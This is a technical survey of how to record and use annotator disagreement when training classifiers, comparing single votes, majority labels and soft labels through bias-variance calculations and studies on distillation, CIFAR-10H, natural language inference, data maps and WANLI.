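When annotators disagree, a dataset can keep a single vote, the majority answer, or the share of votes for each answer (a soft label). Each choice produces a different mix of bias and variance. Most of the evidence on this concerns contested examples, except for research on distillation, where the soft labels come from a network rather than a group of people.

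### One 60–40 question, recorded four ways

If 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% no, the best prediction under squared error is 0.6. The recorded label is therefore an estimate of 0.6, with its own bias and variance.

If 60% of annotators would vote 1 on an example and the rest would vote 0, a single vote is an unbiased estimate of the 0.6 share. Its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, all of it variance. The mean of five independent votes is also unbiased and has a fifth of that variance, 0.048.

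Majority voting over the same five people does much worse. At least three of the five say yes with probability 0.683, so the recorded label (1 for yes, 0 for no) averages 0.683 instead of 0.6. This bias is small, but the label still flips between 0 and 1 nearly as often as one vote does. With a very large panel the majority is always yes, which removes the variance but leaves the label 0.4 away from the correct prediction every time.

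| What the dataset records | Average label | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Mean of five votes | 0.60 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Majority of five votes | 0.68 | 0.007 | 0.217 | 0.223 |
| Majority of very many votes | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |

A majority of any size is a worse estimate of 0.6 than the mean of just two votes, which has an error of 0.12.

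A model pools similar examples, however, which reduces variance but not bias. If it averages the recorded labels of 100 similar questions, each with a 60–40 split, the expected squared error of its estimate is 0.0024 with one vote per question, 0.0090 with the majority of five votes, and 0.0005 with the mean of five. Reducing 500 votes to 100 majorities therefore gives a worse estimate than using 100 single votes.

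Majority labels look better if all we want is the more popular answer. The 100 pooled single votes favour yes about 97% of the time, while the pooled majorities and the pooled means both do so more than 99.9% of the time. We should therefore expect vote shares to improve a model's probabilities far more than its accuracy. (The same choice arises when annotators compare two answers from a language model and a graded preference label can replace a single winner.)

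Averaging ratings also reduces the variance of predictions on unfamiliar data. The least-squares variance is σ² times a factor that depends only on where the training inputs and the new inputs lie. Averaging m ratings per example divides σ² by m without changing that factor, so the variance falls by the same proportion everywhere and by a larger absolute amount far from the training set. In the earlier example with 50 clear points at x = 1 and 50 contested ones at x = 3, five ratings for each contested point would reduce their noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1 and the prediction variance at x = 3 from 0.0083 to 0.0018. When the truth is a curve, the squared bias stays at 0.0036.

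### Soft labels from a teacher network

The main theoretical work on soft labels concerns knowledge distillation. The images in these experiments usually have one recorded class and no vote counts, so the results apply to examples that annotators disagree on only to the extent that the teacher model's predicted probabilities resemble vote shares.

Zhou and colleagues, who treat the hard label as the truth, expect soft labels to raise bias and lower variance. To study how that balance differs between examples, they split the distillation loss into the ordinary hard-label loss, which they associate with reducing bias, and the remainder, which they associate with reducing variance. For each training example, they compare how strongly the two parts push on the student's score for the recorded class, and they call the example a "regularization sample" if the remainder pushes harder. In the simplest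 version of the loss, these are the examples on which the student is more confident in the recorded label than the teacher is, so the soft label lowers the student's confidence.

Zhou and colleagues counted regularization samples on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, for teachers trained with and without label smoothing. Label smoothing mixes each hard label with an equal probability for every class. The smoothed teacher was more accurate (76.55% against 75.61%) but produced worse students. In one setting, the count rose from 17,408 to 24,538 with the smoothed teacher, and the student's accuracy fell from 75.10% to 74.46%. A student trained without a teacher reached 73.26%. Removing the regularization samples altogether also made students worse, so Zhou and colleagues give them a lower weight instead.

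The finding that soft labels act differently on different examples seems solid. Calling the two parts bias and variance is more doubtful, because both are gradients within a single training run.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, prove something stronger, and they start from the opposite idea of the truth. For them the correct target is the true probability of each class, p*(x), and the recorded label is one random draw from it. Fix a model f and compute its average loss on a random training set, either with the drawn labels or with the true probabilities as soft labels. Both averages are right in expectation. The variance of the loss on one example with a drawn label splits into

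Var(loss) = Var( E[loss | x] ) + E( Var[loss | x] ).

The variance of the training objective has two terms. The first arises because some inputs are harder than others, and the second because the label at a given input is random. Training on the true label probabilities removes the second term. This lowers the variance unless the model has the same loss for every label that could occur at a given input, in which case the variance is unchanged.

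On the 60–40 question, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 if the vote is yes and 2.303 if it is no. The difference is 2.197, so the second term is 0.24 × 2.197² = 1.16. For a model that gives yes a probability of 0.6, the second term is only 0.04. Soft labels therefore stabilise the objective most when a model is confident about a question on which people disagree.

But this is the variance of a score for one fixed model, whereas the decomposition concerns the variance of trained models' predictions. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the lemma leaves open why minimising the steadier objective should make the student more accurate. Menon and colleagues connect the two with an upper bound on the student's error that shrinks as the variance of the objective does, but the error need not shrink with the bound. For simple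 models the connection is direct. If logistic regression is well specified and the targets are the exact probabilities, any training set that determines the weights gives the true ones, so the predictions have zero variance. In Menon and colleagues' simulation with ten features and between 5 and 500 training examples, exact probabilities improved accuracy mostly when there were few examples.

For a student trained on an imperfect teacher's probabilities, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the student's training objective and its true expected loss by the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the distilled loss across inputs, divided by the number of examples N. The second grows with the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and more examples do not reduce it. That distance has its own bias and variance. The bound assumes that teacher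 and student train on separate data, and Menon and colleagues warn that it may be loose. It is probably too pessimistic for human votes, because voting errors on different examples are independent and average out, while a teacher can repeat the same mistake on every similar input.

Their experiments fit the idea that the quality of a teacher's probabilities matters more than its accuracy. They trained teachers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into the same small student. The teachers' accuracy rose with depth, but beyond 14 layers their cross-entropy on test data got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a synthetic task, they distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing which class it ranked highest, and the student's accuracy fell.

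Menon and colleagues' definition of the truth is the natural one for contested examples, and under it a soft label of 0.6 is exactly right for the 60–40 question. Neither their analysis nor Zhou and colleagues' covers every way distillation could help. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews an analysis of repeated self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. In that analysis, the benefit comes from shrinking the model's coefficients, a form of regularisation, rather than from better targets.

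### Experiments with human votes

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human votes that much later work relies on. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Each of 2,571 people classified 200 images, giving about 51 votes per image. Most of the disagreement falls on roughly 30% of the images.

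They trained eight network designs on 9,000 of these images at a time, using either vote shares or the usual hard labels, and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training set. In ImageNet-Far, the most distant test set, ibexes and gazelles count as deer and zebras count as horses. Vote shares improved accuracy for every design on every test set. The average gain was one percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (83.5% to 84.5%) and two points on ImageNet-Far (49.4% to 51.4%). Cross-entropy fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far.

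The study by Peterson and colleagues is the best-known evidence that training on disagreement improves performance on out-of-distribution data. It partly matches the variance account, which predicts a benefit that grows with distance from the training data, but the share of errors removed fell from about 6% on CIFAR-10 to 4% on ImageNet-Far. The drop in cross-entropy may mostly reflect less overconfidence, since the networks trained on hard labels were much more confident when they were wrong. Peterson and colleagues did not measure bias or variance.

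In one control experiment, they averaged the votes within each class, so that every cat image received the same soft label, and fine-tuned networks on these ten labels. For VGG, one of the eight designs, the cross-entropy on a newly collected test set was 0.59 after fine-tuning on hard labels, 0.49 with the class averages and 0.48 with each image's own votes. For PyramidNet, the class averages did slightly better than the individual votes (0.32 against 0.34). Individual votes had a clear advantage only in predicting how people would vote on held-out images. Much of the benefit on new images may therefore come from learning which classes resemble each other rather than from reducing the noise in the labels of particular contested images.

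In natural language inference, label smoothing is a poorer substitute for human votes. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned a language model on ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues' dataset with 100 votes per pair, using vote shares, majority labels or smoothed majority labels. The KL divergence from the human votes on held-out pairs was 0.136 with vote shares, 0.226 with majority labels and 0.175 with the best smoothing. To test whether the model was unsure about the same pairs as people, Kohli correlated the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the votes. The correlation was 0.64 with vote shares and between 0.45 and 0.49 with every strength of smoothing. Accuracy barely differed, at 77.8% with vote shares and 76.9% with majority labels.

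Smoothing falls short because it reduces bias on disputed questions but adds bias on clear ones. On the 60–40 question, strong smoothing turns a recorded "yes" into 0.75, which cuts the squared bias from 0.16 to 0.0225. The same smoothing adds 0.0625 on a question that everyone answers with yes. Kohli found this trade-off in practice. The strongest smoothing beat vote shares on the most disputed third of pairs (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167) but did far worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

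Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, a set of politeness ratings called POPQUORN, and 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H chosen to include many disputed ones. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. By their figures, vote shares lowered the KL divergence from annotators by 32% for the images, 16% for POPQUORN and 13% for ChaosNLI, which averages about 20%, although they report an average of 32%. Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI, from 51.8% to 55.3%, and was about the same on the other two. All the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the study doesn't test out-of-distribution generalisation.

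Singh and colleagues argue that the vote distribution is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. With 100 votes per example, the distinction hardly matters. POPQUORN has only about 6.7 votes per text, so its vote shares are clearly estimates, and their error variance would be about 0.036 on a 60–40 question.

The advantage of soft labels can disappear when each example has few votes. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained classifiers on Reddit comments that three to five annotators had sorted into 28 emotions. For three standard kinds of classifier, predictions were slightly farther from the annotators' votes after training on soft labels (a divergence of 0.528 to 0.538) than after training on majority labels (0.516 to 0.524). Error in the labels does not explain this, since the mean of three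 votes is a better estimate than their majority (a mean squared error of 0.08 against 0.23 on the 60–40 question). The cause may lie in how the classifiers trained. The test is also imprecise, because it compares the predictions with votes as sparse as those used in training.

### One vote at a time

Another way to use the votes is to train on one vote per image at a time and change that vote during training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tried this on CIFAR-10H in *Same Target, Different Basins*. At the start of each epoch, their method draws one hard label for each image from its votes. A variant called multipass cycles through the recorded votes in a fixed order.

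Let p be the vote shares for an image and q the model's prediction. If the label y is a random vote, the expected cross-entropy is

E[−log q(y)] = −Σ p(k) log q(k),

which is the soft-label loss. The expected objective is therefore identical. The same identity covers the method that *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) calls separation, which averages the loss over an example's individual votes.

Training on soft labels and training on sampled votes differ in how noisy each step is. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the model would alter the loss fastest. With soft labels the gradient at the model's output is q − p, and with a sampled vote it is q minus a vector that has a 1 for the drawn class. Sampling adds 1 − Σ p(k)² to the expected squared length of this gradient. That is zero for a unanimous image, 0.18 for a 90–10 split and 0.48 for a 60–40 split, so sampling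 adds noise only for images that people disagree about.

Soft labels have less variance than sampled votes, but the two methods tied when trained on the full vote distributions. Cross-entropy against the human votes was 0.505 for sampled votes and 0.510 for soft labels, and accuracy was about 87% for both. Majority labels did much worse on cross-entropy, at 0.728. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then kept only 5, 10, 25 or 50 simulated votes per image. Showing the model one vote at a time beat soft labels in all twelve comparisons. With ten votes, for example, multipass scored 0.537 and soft labels 0.579. The evidence is weaker than this consistency suggests, because there were five runs per setting and none of the twelve differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft labels also scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests considerable chance variation.

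Part of the explanation is that two different quantities are called variance. The noise that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh add varies from step to step within one training run, while the variance in the bias-variance decomposition is between finished models. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) also deals with the first kind. For a model with a single best solution, noise within the run would mostly slow the approach to it. A neural network has many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and noise can affect which one it reaches.

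Some of the measurements support this. The largest curvature of the loss around the finished model was 105 with sampled votes and 242 with soft labels, so small changes to the weights raised the loss less with sampled votes. Models trained from different random seeds were also more alike with sampled votes (0.92 against 0.89 on a similarity score for internal representations), and they relied on more similar parts of each image. Sampling votes adds noise within each run, but it may reduce the variance in predictions between runs, which these scores do not measure directly.

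Flatness alone can't be the reason. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions between images, they got the flattest solution of all, with a curvature of 18, but accuracy was near chance. This control is limited because it gave images votes from other classes, instead of shuffling votes only within each class. Randomness isn't essential either, since multipass follows a fixed order and did as well as random draws. Changing the labels often does seem to matter. When the sampled label stayed fixed for 50 epochs instead of one, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to learn individual votes.

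The OOD evidence concerns detection, or how well a model's scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, rather than accuracy on unfamiliar images. Against CIFAR-100 images, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that sampled votes beat soft labels on all six scores they tried. The differences were less than 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only two were significant. Against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the methods that show one vote at a time did better than soft labels on five of the six scores. That comparison used ten runs with soft labels and five with the other methods. All these results come from one dataset and one small network.

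### More votes or more examples

Each vote on an old example could have been used to label a new one instead. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this trade-off for labels with a hidden correct answer, where annotators differ only because they make mistakes. Contested examples are different, and the result in the earlier table reverses when disagreement comes only from mistakes. If five annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel is almost always right. The vote share stays near 0.6, which gives a squared bias of 0.16 against a truth of 1. Whether to train on the majority label or the vote shares therefore depends on whether the minority are mistaken.

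Sheng and colleagues simulated such annotators on 12 datasets and trained decision trees. Repeated labelling sometimes beat labelling new examples even when the unlabelled examples were free, and it helped much more when they were expensive. Relabelling selected examples, such as those with conflicting votes, worked better than relabelling all of them equally.

For contested examples and vote shares, a small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a model pools a group of similar examples to estimate their average vote share. Let τ² be the variance of the true shares between examples in the group, and v the average variance of a single vote around its example's true share. With E examples and m votes each, the variance of the estimate is

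(τ² + v/m) / E.

If only votes cost money, a budget of B votes gives (mτ² + v)/B, which is smallest at m = 1, with one vote each on as many examples as possible. If an example costs c times as much as a vote, the best number of votes per example is √(c·v/τ²). With v = 0.22 and τ² = 0.02, that is about three votes when an example costs the same as a vote and about ten when it costs ten times as much.

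Recent evidence on emotion labels is consistent with the case where votes are the main cost. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how well a few of a panel's votes predict the rest. At a fixed budget, spreading votes evenly over examples beat concentrating them on fewer examples in all 15 settings, and significantly in 14. Further votes on the same example still helped, but by less each time. On one dataset, the first additional vote improved the log-likelihood by 0.58 and the next by 0.22. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression, where the variance between students falls in proportion to 1/k when each target is the average of k teacher responses.

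Kohli kept the number of training pairs at 2,179 and varied the votes on each from 3 to 100. Ten votes per pair were enough for 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence, but learning which pairs people dispute took 20 to 50 votes, because that depends on estimating the rarer answers well. The experiment does not show whether ten votes on each of 2,179 pairs are more useful than one vote on each of 21,790.

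None of these studies tests how best to spend a rating budget under distribution shift. The least-squares formulas suggest that new examples then have a further advantage if they come from the same region as the new data. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, suppose there are 100 clear examples at x = 1, the new data is at x = 3, and the budget covers 100 more ratings. A second rating for every existing example halves the prediction variance, from 0.0090 to 0.0045. One rating each for 100 new, contested examples at x = 3 lowers it to 0.0041, even with five times the noise variance and an unweighted fit. If the true function is a curve, the new examples also remove nearly all of the squared bias, which second ratings leave unchanged.

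## Choosing which examples to train on: those a model wavers over and those people dispute

Collecting more annotator votes can improve a training set, and so can leaving examples out, usually the ones annotators dispute. Swayamdipta and colleagues instead kept only wavering examples, those on which a model's probability for the recorded label fluctuated during training, and accuracy on out-of-distribution data rose. Wavering examples are not necessarily disputed ones, though, and studies that select by annotator agreement mostly find that disputed examples do harm.

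### Training on the wavering third

The data maps behind this result plot each training example by its confidence and variability, which are the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the probability the model gives the recorded label over training. Most examples are "easy-to-learn", with high confidence and low variability. A smaller group is "hard-to-learn", with low confidence and low variability. The examples the model wavers over have high variability, and their confidence may or may not be high. Confidence limits variability, since σ² ≤ μ(1 − μ). An example with a confidence of 0.95 can't have a variability above 0.22, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5.

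Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to map four datasets: WinoGrande (about 40,000 pronoun puzzles), the inference datasets SNLI (549,000 pairs) and MultiNLI (393,000 pairs), and QNLI (105,000 pairs of a question and a sentence, where the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer). For each dataset, they then trained a new copy of the model on only the 33% of examples with the highest variability. For comparison, they also trained on the full set, on a random third, and on the third with the lowest confidence.

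The OOD tests came from other sources. WSC is the older set of pronoun puzzles on which WinoGrande is modelled. NLI Diagnostics consists of inference pairs that test particular features of language, such as negation or word meaning. Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages that contain the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data and OOD test | Wavering third | Hard-to-learn third | Random third | Full set |
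|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, tested on WSC | 87.6 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| SNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 63.5 | 62.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| MultiNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 66.9 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| QNLI, tested on Adversarial SQuAD | 83.9 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 81.7 |

Training on the third of the examples that the model wavered over gave higher scores than training on the full set on every out-of-distribution test, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. On familiar data the scores were about the same, except on WinoGrande, where training on the selected third gave 78.7% against 79.7% for the full set. That was still well above the 73.3% from training on a random third.

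These gains come from three random seeds per setting. The WinoGrande and QNLI figures are averages, but for SNLI and MultiNLI the published tables report the best of the three seeds, which favours the method whose results vary more between seeds. WSC has only 424 questions, so the gain there amounts to about seven questions. The QNLI gain is more reliable, at about 117 of 5,324 test examples. The method saves no computation, because drawing the map requires training on the full dataset first.

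Training on wavering examples also failed when there were too few of them. On WinoGrande, the model learned well from the most wavering 25% of examples or more. With the most wavering 17% (about 6,900 puzzles) or less, it stayed at chance however often Swayamdipta and colleagues restarted training, although it learned from random subsets until they shrank to 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn examples restored learning, and the model was then more accurate on familiar data than one trained on a random 17%. On WSC, however, it only matched the model trained on the random subset or did worse, so the advantage on new data was gone at this size. Swayamdipta and colleagues treat the inability to learn as an optimisation failure and note that large models often fail to train on small datasets. The bias-variance decomposition can describe this failure, since a model that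 makes the same uninformative prediction in every run has an error that is nearly all bias, but the theory in the earlier sections does not predict it.

### Wavering and disagreement are different things

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested how their map relates to human judgement, but others who cite the study often leave out the result. Each pair in SNLI's development set has labels from five annotators. To score agreement on a pair, the researchers checked whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, then averaged over the annotators. They trained the model on the training and development sets combined, using only the majority labels, so that every development pair had a place on the map.

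Annotators largely agreed on high-confidence pairs and often disagreed on low-confidence ones. Once confidence was known, variability gave little further information about agreement. Wavering examples may still be more contested than the average example, because most of the dataset has high confidence, which wavering examples need not have. But they are not noticeably more contested than steadier examples with the same confidence. The experiment selected examples by variability, so it doesn't show that contested examples help. The check covers one dataset with five votes per pair, and SNLI's development set leaves out pairs without a majority, which are among the most contested.

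The low-confidence region contains mislabelled examples as well as disputed ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing easy-to-learn examples because their original labels were probably right, and retrained the model. The flipped examples fell to low confidence, and some moved towards higher variability. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped examples from clean ones perfectly in a balanced test, while one that used only variability reached an F1 score of 70%. (F1 combines the share of flipped examples found with the share of flagged examples that really were flipped.) On the original labels, the confidence classifier flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples but about 15,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset without seeing the original labels. In SNLI, 76% of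 the flagged pairs were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, against 4% of the unflagged ones. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

### Lower bias or lower variance

Lower bias is one explanation for how training on a third of the data can work better than training on all of it. Datasets written by crowdworkers contain many spurious features, and a model that relies on them makes the same mistakes in every run. Suppose that a shortcut gives the recorded label for 900 of 1,000 training examples. The model quickly becomes confident about the 900, but its predictions for the 100 exceptions waver as it learns the shortcut and then corrects for it. If all 100 exceptions end up in the third of examples that the model wavers over most, the shortcut is right for only 233 of those 333 examples, or 70% instead of 90%, and relying on it helps much less. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022)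 propose roughly this account in *WANLI*.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, so any such correlation is spurious. For every word in SNLI, they tested whether the labels of the examples containing it departed from an even three-way split by more than chance, using a threshold strict enough to account for testing 28,000 words. They then took the SNLI examples a model wavers over, balanced the labels, and compared them with a random SNLI sample of the same size. Far fewer words crossed the threshold in the examples the model wavers over. The drop occurred among both common words with slight correlations and rarer words that almost determine the label.

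Gardner and colleagues also show why a larger dataset doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a word should appear equally often with each of a task's two labels, but when crowdworkers think of an example that pairs it with the "wrong" label, they discard the example with probability r and think of another. The word then appears with the "right" label in a fraction 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the variance of the estimate but leaves its bias unchanged, because the estimate gets closer to 67% rather than 50%.

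This evidence concerns the datasets, since Gardner and colleagues did not train models on the two samples. They call their analysis of the wavering examples a source of intuition and not a rigorous result. However, they found that models do pick up correlations between words and labels. When they gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input, the model gave a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly tied to that label than for the words least tied to it. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether such correlations make models less robust.

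There is less evidence for the other step, that exceptions to a shortcut become wavering examples. Adila and Kang (2021), in *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tracked pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut, which is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Between the second and eighth epochs, the pairs that break the shortcut either stayed hard-to-learn or moved towards the wavering region. Adila and Kang used one seed, identified the pattern from plots, and call the study preliminary.

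#### An experiment on the exceptions themselves

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) kept every training example but changed how much each one counted. They first trained a deliberately weak model, with 4 million parameters, on MultiNLI. Of the 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong, 46% were pairs it had labelled as contradictions, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis. Another 51% were pairs it had labelled as entailments, mostly with heavy word overlap. The weak model's confident errors can therefore be used to find exceptions to known shortcuts without anyone listing the shortcuts in advance.

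They then froze the weak model and trained BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, so that the sum of the two models' scores for each label fitted the data. BERT therefore receives large corrections on examples the weak model gets confidently wrong, and almost none on those it gets confidently right. At test time they used BERT alone. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of inference pairs whose two sentences share many words, half of which are entailments.

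| Accuracy in percent, six runs (standard deviation) | Ordinary training | Training against the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, entailed half | 98.1 (0.6) | 81.1 (8.1) |
| HANS, non-entailed half | 26.7 (6.2) | 56.4 (5.9) |
| MultiNLI (familiar data) | 84.5 (0.3) | 81.4 (0.4) |

Average accuracy on HANS rose from about 62% to 69%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by three points. On the non-entailed half of HANS, the average changed by 30 points but the spread between runs stayed the same. On the entailed half, the spread grew. This looks like a fall in bias but not in variance, though these overall scores can hide differences between runs.

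The loss on the entailed half suggests overcorrection. Data selection could cause the same problem. In the invented example, if the selected subset had only 170 examples and included all 100 exceptions, the shortcut would be correct 41% of the time, so a model could learn to predict the opposite of the shortcut's answer.

#### What the variance explanation can and can't cover

The argument that training on examples a model wavers over lowers variance comes from logistic regression, where an example near the decision boundary carries far more information than an obvious one. If a model wavers over examples near its boundary, the third of the data it wavers over most should fix the boundary more precisely than a random third, which would explain why training on that third works better.

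The trade-off is much less able to explain why training on the third of the examples that the model wavers over works better than training on the full set. In a well-specified model fitted by maximum likelihood, information from separate examples adds up, so in large samples discarding examples can only raise the variance. Examples with noisy labels are the exception, since deleting them can lower the variance of an unweighted fit, as the least-squares example showed. But WinoGrande has very few detectable label errors, and Swayamdipta and colleagues report that removing them made no large difference in a preliminary experiment.

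A rough calculation also suggests that there was not enough variance to remove. If the part of the error due to the choice of training examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a random third of the data has three times as much of it as the full set. The full set's share is then half the accuracy gap between the two. For WinoGrande, that is half of 0.4 points, or 0.2 points.

| OOD test | Points left to gain by removing all sampling variance | Points gained by the wavering third |
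|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, tested on WSC | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| SNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| MultiNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| QNLI, tested on Adversarial SQuAD | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The observed gain is larger every time, though only slightly on QNLI. The calculation is crude because accuracy does not divide neatly into bias and variance, the variance between random seeds does not necessarily shrink as data grow, and two of the rows use best-of-three scores. Even so, lower bias seems the better explanation for most of the gain over the full set.

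A direct test would be to train many models on each subset and average their predictions. Variance would explain the full-set models' weaker results on unfamiliar data if their average did as well there as a model trained on the third of examples that models waver over, and bias would explain them if the average kept making the same mistakes. Neither Swayamdipta and colleagues nor Gardner and colleagues ran this comparison.

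#### Writing new examples like the wavering ones

To build the dataset WANLI, Liu and colleagues went further and generated new examples that a model was likely to waver over. They started with the 25% of premise-hypothesis pairs in MultiNLI that a trained model wavered over most. For each, they found the four pairs with the same label that the model represented most similarly. These groups tended to share a pattern of reasoning, such as a premise about 5% and a hypothesis about the other 95%. The language model GPT-3 then wrote new pairs in the same pattern. Liu and colleagues kept the half on which the MultiNLI model's predictions varied most between its saved epochs, and two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair, with the option of revising or discarding it. After this review, 107,885 of the 118,724 pairs remained.

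RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI beat the same model trained on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-distribution tests, despite having only a quarter as much training data. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, from 68.5% to 72.7% on NLI Diagnostics, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI worsened results on seven of the eight tests. The extra data should reduce variance, so the drop again suggests that MultiNLI adds bias. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses, and so had no legitimate way to infer the label, scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI.

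But WANLI differs from MultiNLI in much more than its use of examples a model wavers over. GPT-3 wrote most of the text. Only 15% of the pairs are contradictions, and several of the OOD tests merge contradiction with neutral, so the mix of labels alone could change the scores. Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with each step left out in turn, so nobody knows how much selecting wavering examples contributed. WANLI also has its own spurious correlations between labels and words such as "second" and "was".

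Liu and colleagues' study also can't settle whether to train on examples that people dispute, because they kept these examples in the training set and did not test what happens without them. When the two crowdworkers disagreed about a pair, Liu and colleagues recorded one of their labels at random. This single-vote method is unbiased but noisy. Many of the disagreements were real differences of interpretation, for example over whether a fall of "almost half" counts as a fall of half.

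### Selecting by annotator agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) tested how training on examples that people dispute affects a model, which the data-map study is sometimes thought to have done. They collected tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement, and five crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was offensive. They excluded workers who scored below 70% on tweets that three experts had labelled unanimously. They then sorted the tweets by vote (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2) and built training sets of 900 tweets per level, with equal numbers from each topic and equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. They trained BERT on the majority labels.

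Each model was tested on the topics it had trained on. Other models were trained on two topics and tested on the third, with a third less training data. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Votes on the training tweets | Familiar topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.746 | 0.719 |
| 4–1 | 0.734 | 0.677 |
| 3–2 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.755 | 0.732 |
| All three levels | 0.745 | 0.722 |

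Contested tweets made much worse training data than unanimous ones, and the gap widened from 0.107 on familiar topics to 0.152 on a new one. The least-squares formula predicts this pattern, because label noise multiplies a factor that grows as the new data get further from the training data. The smaller training sets may account for part of the widening. When Leonardelli and colleagues first trained BERT on a larger general set of abusive tweets, the gap widened only from 0.074 to 0.089.

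Adding the tweets that split annotators 3–2 to the rest increased the training set by half and lowered the score by 0.01 in both settings. This matches the earlier worked example, in which deleting contested examples from the same region as the clear ones lowered the variance of an unweighted fit. Leonardelli and colleagues did not choose contested tweets that resembled the new topic, so their experiment did not meet the condition under which the theory favours contested examples.

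When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the labels on 3–2 tweets with random ones, the score of a model trained only on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505. With all three levels of agreement in the training set, randomising the 3–2 labels lowered the score by 0.026. So the majority label on a contested tweet carries some information, but apparently not enough to outweigh the noise that comes with it. Leonardelli and colleagues did not try training on vote shares, which would keep more of that information.

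Contested tweets were also the hardest to classify. The best model scored 0.860 on 5–0 test tweets and 0.574 on 3–2 ones. Part of this shortfall is in the test labels, not the model. If a share p of all people would call a tweet offensive, and five of them split 3–2, the probability that the majority said "offensive" is

p³(1 − p)² / [ p³(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)³ ] = p.

A 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as one vote. If 60% of people agree on a tweet's label, even a model that always gives the more popular answer would match the recorded label only 60% of the time.

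Disagreement between models moderately predicted disagreement between people. Leonardelli and colleagues ran five BERT classifiers, trained on slightly different data, over 400,000 tweets, then chose equal numbers on which the classifiers split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 for people to annotate. The correlation between the classifiers' agreement and the annotators' agreement was 0.51. Choosing equal numbers made contested tweets a far larger share of the sample than of Twitter. The researchers estimate that about 12% of the 400,000 would split annotators 3–2.

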